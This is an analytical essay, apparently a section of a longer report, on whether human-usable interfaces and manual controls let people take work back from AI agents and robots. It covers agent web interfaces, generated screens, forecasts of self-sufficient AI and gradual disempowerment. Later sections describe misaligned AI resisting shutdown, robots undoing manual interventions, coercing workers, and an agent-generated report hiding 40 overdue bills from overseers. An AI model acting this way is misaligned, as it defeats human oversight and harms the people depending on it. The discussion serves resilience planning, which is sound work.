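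### Websites with a second entrance for agents

Some researchers think the web should have separate interfaces for agents. Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) argue in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that the two usual routes, web pages and APIs, both suit agents badly. A screenshot of a page leaves out whatever is hidden in a closed menu. The page's code contains everything, but it can run to more than a million tokens, so a task with 20 steps could cost about $40 at the prices they assumed. An API may not have a command for something as simple as sorting a list of products. The cost estimate looks high now, but screenshots and APIs still have these limits.

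One paper proposes an "agentic web interface", which would give agents a compact description of a site and a standard set of actions. The paper sets out six design principles but no working version. The interface should be standardised, human-centric, safe, cheap to host and easy for developers to adopt, and it should represent pages efficiently.

Lù and colleagues use "human-centric" to mean that agents should serve people and preserve their agency, safety and privacy. In their example, a person pauses an agent in the middle of a task and asks for something different. That is valuable, but it requires a working agent. If an agent asked to book a flight to Boston keeps choosing Austin, the traveller can prevent a wrong booking by pausing it and may get the right one by steering it. If the agent has stopped responding, the traveller needs a page with dates, flights and a payment form. A website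 could therefore satisfy the human-centric principle without being human-operable.

But their proposal doesn't call for removing human screens, and it could even protect them. When an agent uses a website the way a person does, the site has to produce whole pages for it, which can slow the site down for everyone. Site owners respond with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. As agents get better at solving them, the puzzles get harder, and some people can no longer pass. The preservation argument depends on machines helping to keep the interfaces they use, but here their use makes the interface worse for people. If agents had a separate interface, they could wait in their own queue while people used the ordinary pages. Lù and colleagues also suggest that a site might deliberately allow agents fewer actions than people, which is the opposite of offering functions only to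 agents.

*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes VOIX, a system from the Technical University of Darmstadt that lets AI agents use the same web pages as people. VOIX adds two elements to a page's code. A "tool" element describes an action and the information it needs, and a "context" element describes the current state. A to-do list, for example, keeps the usual box and button for adding a task, but its code also declares a tool for adding one. A browser extension collects these declarations and passes them to an AI model with the user's request. The model picks a tool without having to look at the button, the extension triggers the tool, and the website's own code adds the task.

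Keeping the human controls takes little extra work under this arrangement, because the button and the tool can run the same code. The person and the agent also see the same list, so either can continue where the other stopped. In a three-day test, 16 developers with varying experience built working websites with VOIX. This shows that developers can learn the system, but not whether they would still be updating both the button and the tool after three years. Schultze and colleagues note that when a program offers several ways to do things, developers must keep the features aligned, which makes development considerably more complex. A company under pressure to save money could stop doing that work.

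WebMCP, a proposed browser standard from engineers at Google and Microsoft, works in much the same way. A page registers functions with the browser, each with a name, a description and a list of the information it needs, and an agent in the browser can then call them. In the proposal, the human page is the main interface and the agent's functions are an addition. Its designers intended it for a person and an agent working together in an open browser tab.

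Both designs therefore make it easy for website owners to maintain both interfaces, but neither forces them to. The agent's commands depend on the page's code, so nothing on the page has to be visible. A developer could publish an almost blank page full of tool declarations, and an agent using VOIX could still use it, but people would find little on it to use.

### Customers, accessibility and old habits

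The strongest reason to keep screens is that people still want to use them. Many shoppers like to look at shoes before buying them, and a shop that earns money from advertising needs someone to see the advertisements. Amazon went to court in November 2025 to stop Perplexity's browser agent from shopping on its site. Business software has human users too. The travel company Engine says its support agent resolves half of its customer chats without a person, so employees still handle the other half and need screens to look up the bookings.

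This protection is uneven. An insurer has to keep a public website as long as some customers prefer to make their own claims. It has much less reason to keep the internal screens its staff used to assess those claims once agents do nearly all of the assessing. If it drops those screens and the agents later fail, customers could still send in claims, but staff would have no good way to process them. The screens people most need for taking work back from agents may therefore have the fewest daily users.

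Accessibility law helps in a more limited way. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, requires online shops and consumer banks, among others, to make their services usable by disabled people. Rules like this are one reason companies pay for improvements such as Salesforce's 400 per cent zoom. But they mostly govern the quality of the interfaces a company offers and don't require a screen for every function. They could even lead companies to remove screens sooner. If only three employees use a page, and the company has to pay for an accessibility review each time the page changes, deleting it may be the cheapest way to comply.

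Agents and disabled people also benefit from some of the same work. Browsers turn each page into an accessibility tree, a simplified outline of its headings, fields and buttons that screen-reading software can speak aloud. Some web agents read this outline too, as Lù and colleagues note. A developer who labels an unnamed button "Submit claim" so that agents can find it also helps a blind customer. This is the strongest form of the preservation argument, because developers improve a human interface in order to serve machines. The argument holds only as long as agents use that interface, and VOIX, WebMCP and direct commands all give them something easier to read.

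### What happened to mainframe screens

Before AI agents, other programs also operated screens designed for people. In 1971 IBM introduced the 3270 family of terminals for its mainframes, the large central computers that banks, insurers and governments relied on. A typical screen showed 24 lines of 80 characters, and a clerk moved from field to field, typing in account numbers and amounts. Programmers later wrote software that imitated a terminal, a technique called screen-scraping. The software received the same characters as the clerk's screen, read the balance from a fixed position, such as the 40th character of line six, and sent back keystrokes.

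Robotic process automation (RPA) extended the idea to Windows programs and websites. A software robot follows a script of clicks and keystrokes, for instance to copy an address from an email into a billing program. Companies such as UiPath and Blue Prism sold RPA as a way to automate office work without changing the programs. GUI agents have the same selling point.

Screen-scraping and RPA probably prolonged the life of old screens. They let a bank connect a new website to an old mainframe program for far less than replacing the program would cost, which reduced the pressure to replace it. They also made the screens risky to change, because moving the balance from line six to line seven would break every script that read line six. The terminals themselves have almost disappeared, but many organisations still run 3270 screens in a window on an ordinary computer.

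It is hard to say how much screen-scraping has helped mainframe programs survive. These programs are also reliable, expensive to rewrite, and full of rules that nobody has written down anywhere else. A fair test would compare similar organisations that did and did not use screen-scraping, but no such study seems to exist. The history supports the modest claim that machines which read a screen give its owner one more reason to keep it unchanged.

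Leaving a screen alone also falls short of the third premise, which requires that screens be renewed. A bank that puts a modern web page in front of its mainframe may keep the old screen only because a program reads it. The staff learn the web page instead. If the link between the two failed, the bank would have to find people who still knew the old codes and function keys. The old screen would still work, but hardly anyone could use it fast enough to be useful.

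AI agents may also give owners less reason than the old scripts did to keep screens unchanged. An agent that can find the balance wherever it appears will still work if a programmer moves it, so the owner is freer to change the screen, for better or worse. Screen-scraping was popular because replacing the underlying program cost so much. AI is lowering that cost because it can read old code and help rewrite it, so the decades that mainframe screens survived are probably a poor guide to how long today's screens will last.

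### Screens made on demand

The best reply to these worries is that nobody needs to keep old screens if AI can make a new one whenever a person wants it. AIforce already offers something like this. The hard parts of a CRM system are the records, permissions and business rules, which remain when the screen is removed. If an agent can build commands for a whole program in a day or so, it can presumably build forms and buttons on top of them about as quickly. On this view, the commands that agents use make it easier for people to start operating the software again themselves, because any future screen can use the same commands.

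This argument seems right in ordinary circumstances. A company that wants its staff to do more of the work next month can ask an AI to build the screens, test them, and train people to use them. The new screens might be much better than the old ones, since they could show someone who uses a program twice a year only the five fields they need.

It works less well in an emergency, and how much less depends on what has failed. Suppose a company's sellers do everything through displays that Claude generates, and Claude is unavailable for a day. Salesforce's servers are still running, and its MCP server also works with ChatGPT and other AI products, so another model could generate new displays. The sellers could also go back to Lightning if it still works and they remember how to use it. Switching may be difficult, since LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) argues that the ready-made interfaces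 Salesforce now sells bring a form of lock-in. But a company that has prepared for the failure of a single AI supplier should be able to cope.

If a company has to turn off all its AI, as in the proposed 72-hour drill, it can't use AI to generate screens, so any screens the staff will need must already exist.

Distrust is a harder problem than an outage, because the AI still works and will produce a screen on request. Suppose a finance department suspects its agents of mishandling overdue bills and asks them for a list of every bill more than 60 days late. There are 300, but the generated screen shows 260. Its total is correct for those 260 bills, and nobody in the department can tell that 40 are missing. This could happen without any deception if the AI made the same mistake about dates when it handled the bills and when it made the list. To check the agents, the department needs a view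 of the records that doesn't depend on them.

Restricting what the AI can build removes part of this risk. Generative Canvas, an earlier Salesforce product, assembles a display from components that the customer's organisation has already approved, rather than drawing an interface from scratch. The "Pay" button would then do what it does elsewhere in the program. But the AI still chooses which components and records to show, so it could leave out the 40 bills.

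A better solution is to generate the screen in advance and save it as an ordinary program. Once the code is fixed, people can inspect it, test it against a known set of bills and run it without any AI. Any mistakes will be the same every day, which makes them easier to find. But Salesforce releases new versions of its software three times a year, and a company using it would have to check after each release that the saved screen still worked. Its staff would also have to practise using the screen. With AI to help, this would cost much less than maintaining screens does today, but the company would still have to decide to pay for it before anything went wrong.

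Personal screens also make it harder for people to learn and take over each other's work. Stokes said that AIforce would help customers "break free of a shared user interface" (Kelly, 2026, *Salesforce wants enterprises to ‘break free of a shared user interface’*). A shared interface can be annoying, but it lets one clerk cover for another, a trainer teach 50 people at once, and a manual show where the button is. If every seller has a different screen, anyone covering for a sick colleague must first work out what that colleague's buttons do. A company could keep one standard layout for emergencies and let people use their own otherwise, as long as everyone used the standard one now and then.

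People also need permission to use a screen. In Salesforce's plug-in for Claude, the agent acts with the seller's permissions, so the seller is also allowed to do the work by hand. Pope explained to Willing that an agent that works alone has its own user record and permissions. If only that agent has permission to approve refunds, an administrator has to give the permission back to the staff. This takes minutes, as long as the administrator is a person who can still log in.

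Generated screens have no exact equivalent in machines and buildings. The closest is a control panel on a tablet, which an AI could design within hours for a truck with electronic steering and brakes. The panel would replace the dials and buttons of a cab, but not its seat, windscreen or heating. Copying software also costs almost nothing. A refund screen that one clerk tests in the morning can be on a thousand desks by the afternoon, but someone has to build, deliver and install a cab or remote station for every cabless truck.

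## Whether machines that can do human jobs make people dispensable

Even if the first three premises of the preservation argument are true, and general-purpose machines do much of the work through human interfaces that owners keep in good repair, people might still have little reason to feel reassured. A mine that keeps its driver's cabs will never have to build new ones, but it could also put robots in them. A robot that can use every tool a person uses can run today's mines, power stations and factories as they are, so their owners no longer need anyone to work there.

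Purpose-built machines would take longer to get that far, because somebody has to redesign each site. A country with 10,000 small factories would need thousands of separate projects, many of which would never pay for themselves under the break-even rule. General-purpose robots can use the existing controls, so keeping those controls in good condition could speed up the replacement of the people who use them.

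### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a group that tests what AI models can do, has described one possible end to this process, a self-sufficient AI population. Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) defines this as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To stay switched on, these systems would have to repair power lines and buildings. To keep growing, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations.

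The definition depends on what AI systems do as well as on what they could do. If people died while they still ran the power stations, even very capable AI might not build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects the delay between AI being able to do such work and doing it to be short, because AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work once they can. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

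Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated this forecast with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robots' bodies. Lee has written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts that robots will have good enough hands, for much the same reasons as Brooks. Cotra suspects that their "brains" are the main reason today's humanoids aren't very useful, as was true of self-driving cars. She wants to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, or whether engineers don't yet know how.

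Lee also stresses repair. A human body can work for decades, but a robot might have to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. Ten million such robots would need 520 million repairs a year, which somebody would have to do.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Cotra points out that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and asks whether we should extrapolate if production keeps doubling. If factories started at 10,000 a year and doubled production annually, they would have built about 10 million robots after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. At that rate, Cotra's ten-year forecast is possible if 10 million robots are enough, the doubling starts now and few robots wear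 out. Lee accepts that growth becomes fairly predictable once it has begun, but doesn't think any existing robots are good enough to begin it.

Lee's main evidence is the slow spread of simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's small delivery robots carrying lunches along a university's pavements and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee believes the hardware needed no major breakthrough. The example is a useful warning about robots with thin profit margins, but it is weaker evidence about chip production, where demand for AI gives companies a much stronger reason to spend on automation.

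Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge beforehand, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

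Lee's example also suggests that taking work back from machines could be hard. The controls in those factories would be intact, but billions of people still couldn't use them to make chips. The same would be true if AI learned the right settings while the last specialists retired.

Neither forecast comes from a model that others could check. Humanoids at work in late 2026 mostly lift and carry things, which fits Lee's description of the present. But Lee's long timeline is based on how quickly human engineers have improved robots, and AI that can do the engineering could shorten it considerably. Cotra's forecast assumes that AI will master mining, construction and repair as well as chip design, so slow progress in any one of them could make the forecast too early. Twenty years seems a better guess than ten, but not by enough to rely on when making plans.

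Lee also says that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after someone has redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. People can turn bigger knobs too, so redesigning the machines for robots would leave them as easy for people to operate as before.

### Would purpose-built machines keep people needed?

Lee expects specialised robots to be cheaper than humanoids for most tasks and to do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, while a person carries parts to the machine, unloads the driverless truck or fixes whatever breaks. He calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine" because a growing number that could simply take a worker's place would suggest that people's share of the work might fall to nothing. If robotics advanced rapidly with few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role.

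If this is right, the preservation argument is almost backwards. Humanoids keep the human controls that purpose-built machines remove, but they also take the remaining work that those machines leave to people.

However, purpose-built machines could end the dependence on people too. The driverless trucks at Yimin and the robots in FANUC's dark factory replaced workers without humanoids. People still maintain these machines, but engineers could in time design parts that specialised machines can replace. Cotra accepts that ending the last of this dependence might take humanoids or something more exotic, but thinks specialised robots could end much of it. She would rather track how many people the AI industry needs, whatever kind of machine replaces them. Keeping humanoids out of workplaces would therefore only delay the end of this dependence at most, and owners who built sites for specialised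 machines instead would remove human controls in the meantime.

### Human hands without human judgement

AI could replace human judgement well before robots replace human physical work. In the debate, Cotra describes people doing unskilled physical work while wearing cameras on their heads and taking instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee thinks this could in theory happen a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

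Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI civilisation would need. Cotra finds it plausible that one could run on millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions of people, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. If a machine in a Chilean mine needs a person for the last 1 per cent of its work, that person has to be at the mine. Others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but nobody seems to have counted them.

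In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a similar arrangement to be the first stage of very rapid industrial growth. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch them, advise them as they worked and coordinate whole projects. This stage could come early because it requires better AI but not better robots.

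Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold. They assume that AI direction makes the average worker about twice as productive and the average firm about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers doubles as office workers lose their jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down. They call their paper a rough research note, and the estimate looks generous. For example, the best firms are more productive partly because they have better equipment, which AI advice through an earpiece can't provide.

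A workplace like this could fail to be human-operable even with people at every control. The workers would practise pulling levers and replacing parts, but the AI would do the planning and diagnosis, the skills people seem most likely to lose without practice. A drill with the earpieces switched off would soon reveal the problem.

These workers would keep some bargaining power, since production would stop if they all stopped working. But an employer could replace any one of them quite easily with a newcomer who followed the same instructions. Davidson and Hadshar note that directing workers with AI might make them more interchangeable, which could also make their wages more equal.

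In the second stage, robots gradually take over the physical work until they can build more robots without human help. Many early robots may be humanoids, because most equipment is designed for human workers. People might keep operating some of the old machines while factories make new ones for the robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect that designing equipment people can't use will eventually bring large gains. On this account, the preservation argument holds only while robots are replacing people.

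That period might be short. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. With today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it could double in about a year, and that the growth rate would double after the stock had doubled another one to five times. They had no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper as production grows, so they borrowed figures from other industries. The estimate also assumes that people allow the expansion to continue and that raw materials don't limit it. Lee's objections about repair apply too, because a factory that mostly repairs robots can't double their number quickly.

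### What happens to people's bargaining power

If machines can do all the work, people might still live well as long as governments and companies continue to serve them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions do this partly because they need people. Voters and customers can influence them deliberately, but companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. About 60 per cent of US economic output goes to workers, and their spending determines much of what the economy produces.

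AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens even if no AI system sought power. A government that taxed AI profits would rely less on its citizens' work, and one with automated security forces would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so can give their citizens less attention.

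The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people. Democratic governments also spend a great deal on pensioners, who do little paid work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet experienced a situation in which almost nobody's work is needed.

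Keeping controls that people can use does little to restore this kind of bargaining power. Train drivers can win a strike because the company has nobody else to operate the controls. If the company owns robots that can drive from the same cab, it can run the trains on the first day of the strike. Converting the line to purpose-built driverless trains, by contrast, would take years of visible construction, during which the drivers could still bargain.

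People could still use the controls to provide for themselves if they had access to them. A town that owned its waterworks could staff the pumps with residents. But workers locked out of a private power station would not benefit from its well-maintained control room, because they would have no authority to operate it.

Kulveit and colleagues also point out that when firms and workers expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in human skill at it, even before the machines can do it. A student who expects driverless trucks may not train as a driver, and a mine that expects them may close its driving school. If the trucks then arrive ten years late, the mine will have too few drivers in the meantime.

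A critical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that this process would disempower everyone. It argues that people would still own the companies and the machines, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned. The people running states and leading AI companies could ask truthful AI systems for warnings and would have strong reasons to keep control. So unless the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its users don't want, the more likely danger is that a small group ends up with most of the power. Its rough guess is that such a concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as aligned AI disempowering all humans.

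This seems a fair criticism of the claim about all of humanity, but it offers little comfort to most people. It also qualifies the claim that people could take the work back, because a mine's drivers could ask to return to their cabs but only the owner could order it.

The same reply argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from AI. Lee made a similar point about robots in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* in 2023, when he expected any AI takeover to take decades. Slow progress in robotics would help, because people who are still needed can refuse to work, but only if they use the time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They regard such limits mainly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder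 to avoid a rule the more money it costs them.

### Recovering from a fault

Human controls are most useful when people are recovering from an ordinary fault, because a broken AI system doesn't resist being replaced.

In 2015, hackers with suspected ties to Russia attacked computers that controlled part of Ukraine's power grid, and about 200,000 people lost electricity. Understanding AI reports that utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. They could do this because the grid had equipment that worked without those computers and the utilities had staff who knew how to use it. AI didn't cause this outage, but utilities would need the same kind of equipment and staff to restore power if a faulty AI were running the grid.

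In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) recommends that infrastructure operators preserve fallbacks, including manual operation. He warns that failures will be extremely difficult to deal with if engineers redesign a system so that it can't function without AI. He accepts that the old methods may be less efficient and that maintaining them alongside AI costs money.

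General-purpose robots make this spending harder to justify. Suppose a mine has robots driving trucks from ordinary cabs, and its owner wants a backup in case the software fails. The owner could keep about 130 drivers in practice, or contract with a second AI company whose software can run the same robots. The contract would probably be much cheaper and would work for many faults, but it wouldn't help if the robots' motors were defective, the network was down, or both companies' software had the same flaw. People are valuable as a fallback because they don't share these weaknesses, but an owner who has never experienced such a failure may not want to pay for them.

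### Reversing a policy

Ten years after its ports were automated, a government might decide that people should do half the work again. It might want to create jobs, or it might worry about depending on a foreign AI company. The AI is still working and doesn't resist, so the ports have months or years to prepare. AI could help by designing new controls and training the crane operators.

Human controls are useful here mainly because they save money and time in switching back to human work, but they don't reduce the ongoing cost of wages. At Amazon's estimated saving of 30 cents an item from robots, going back to human work at a site that ships 100 million items a year would cost $30 million annually. If the site still had its human workstations, the company would avoid the one-time cost of rebuilding them, but it would still pay the $30 million every year. Competitors that kept their robots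 could charge less, and the gap would grow if robots became cheaper.

A lasting reversal therefore needs a government or owner that is willing to pay for it and able to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument matters most here, because people who have lost their economic importance may also find it harder to win such a decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a loss of human influence as permanent only if no realistic way of restoring it remains, and points out that delegating work does not by itself cause a permanent loss. Working controls preserve part of what people would need to restore their influence. Votes, ownership and laws that let people change their minds are probably more important, because controls don't give anyone power over the government, and a government with enough power can order new ones.

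### Recovering from an AI that resists

If a misaligned AI tried to stop people from taking over, its need for human workers would protect people more than the controls would. The Sociable reports that, according to a RAND study, AI would need four things to threaten human extinction, including the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

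This protection has limits, because AI could take control without killing everyone. Cotra thinks AI systems might rule the world while still depending on people for important physical work, which they could get through manipulation or force. This becomes easier as they need fewer people. Tens of millions of workers would be hard to coerce, but an AI that needed only a few thousand might find enough volunteers.

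RAND has also asked officials and analysts to play through a crisis of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

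The players wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a way to shut down particular robots and machines without shutting down everything. Their discussions pointed to a need for manual backups, and some thought off switches would have to be physically built into the machines, since an AI that controlled the software could ignore an electronic command. Many said an effective response might still be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. The designers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise isn't evidence that a real AI could spread that far. But the players' requests suggest which controls experienced officials would first find they lacked.

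Manual controls would help most against an AI that could act only through computers. Workers could disconnect a power station from the network and run it by hand, much as the Ukrainian workers bypassed their computers. If the same AI also controlled general-purpose robots inside the station, a robot could reopen any valve a worker had closed, or lock the control room door and run the station from inside. Lee's 2023 article recommended caution about humanoid robots because they could give a hostile AI a way to act in the physical world.

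A control can protect people against such an AI only if they can reach it and the AI's robots can't. A power station could keep its manual switches off the network, in a building that only people may enter, but people would then have to maintain both the switches and the building. Since no machine would use these switches, they would last only as long as someone was willing to pay for them.
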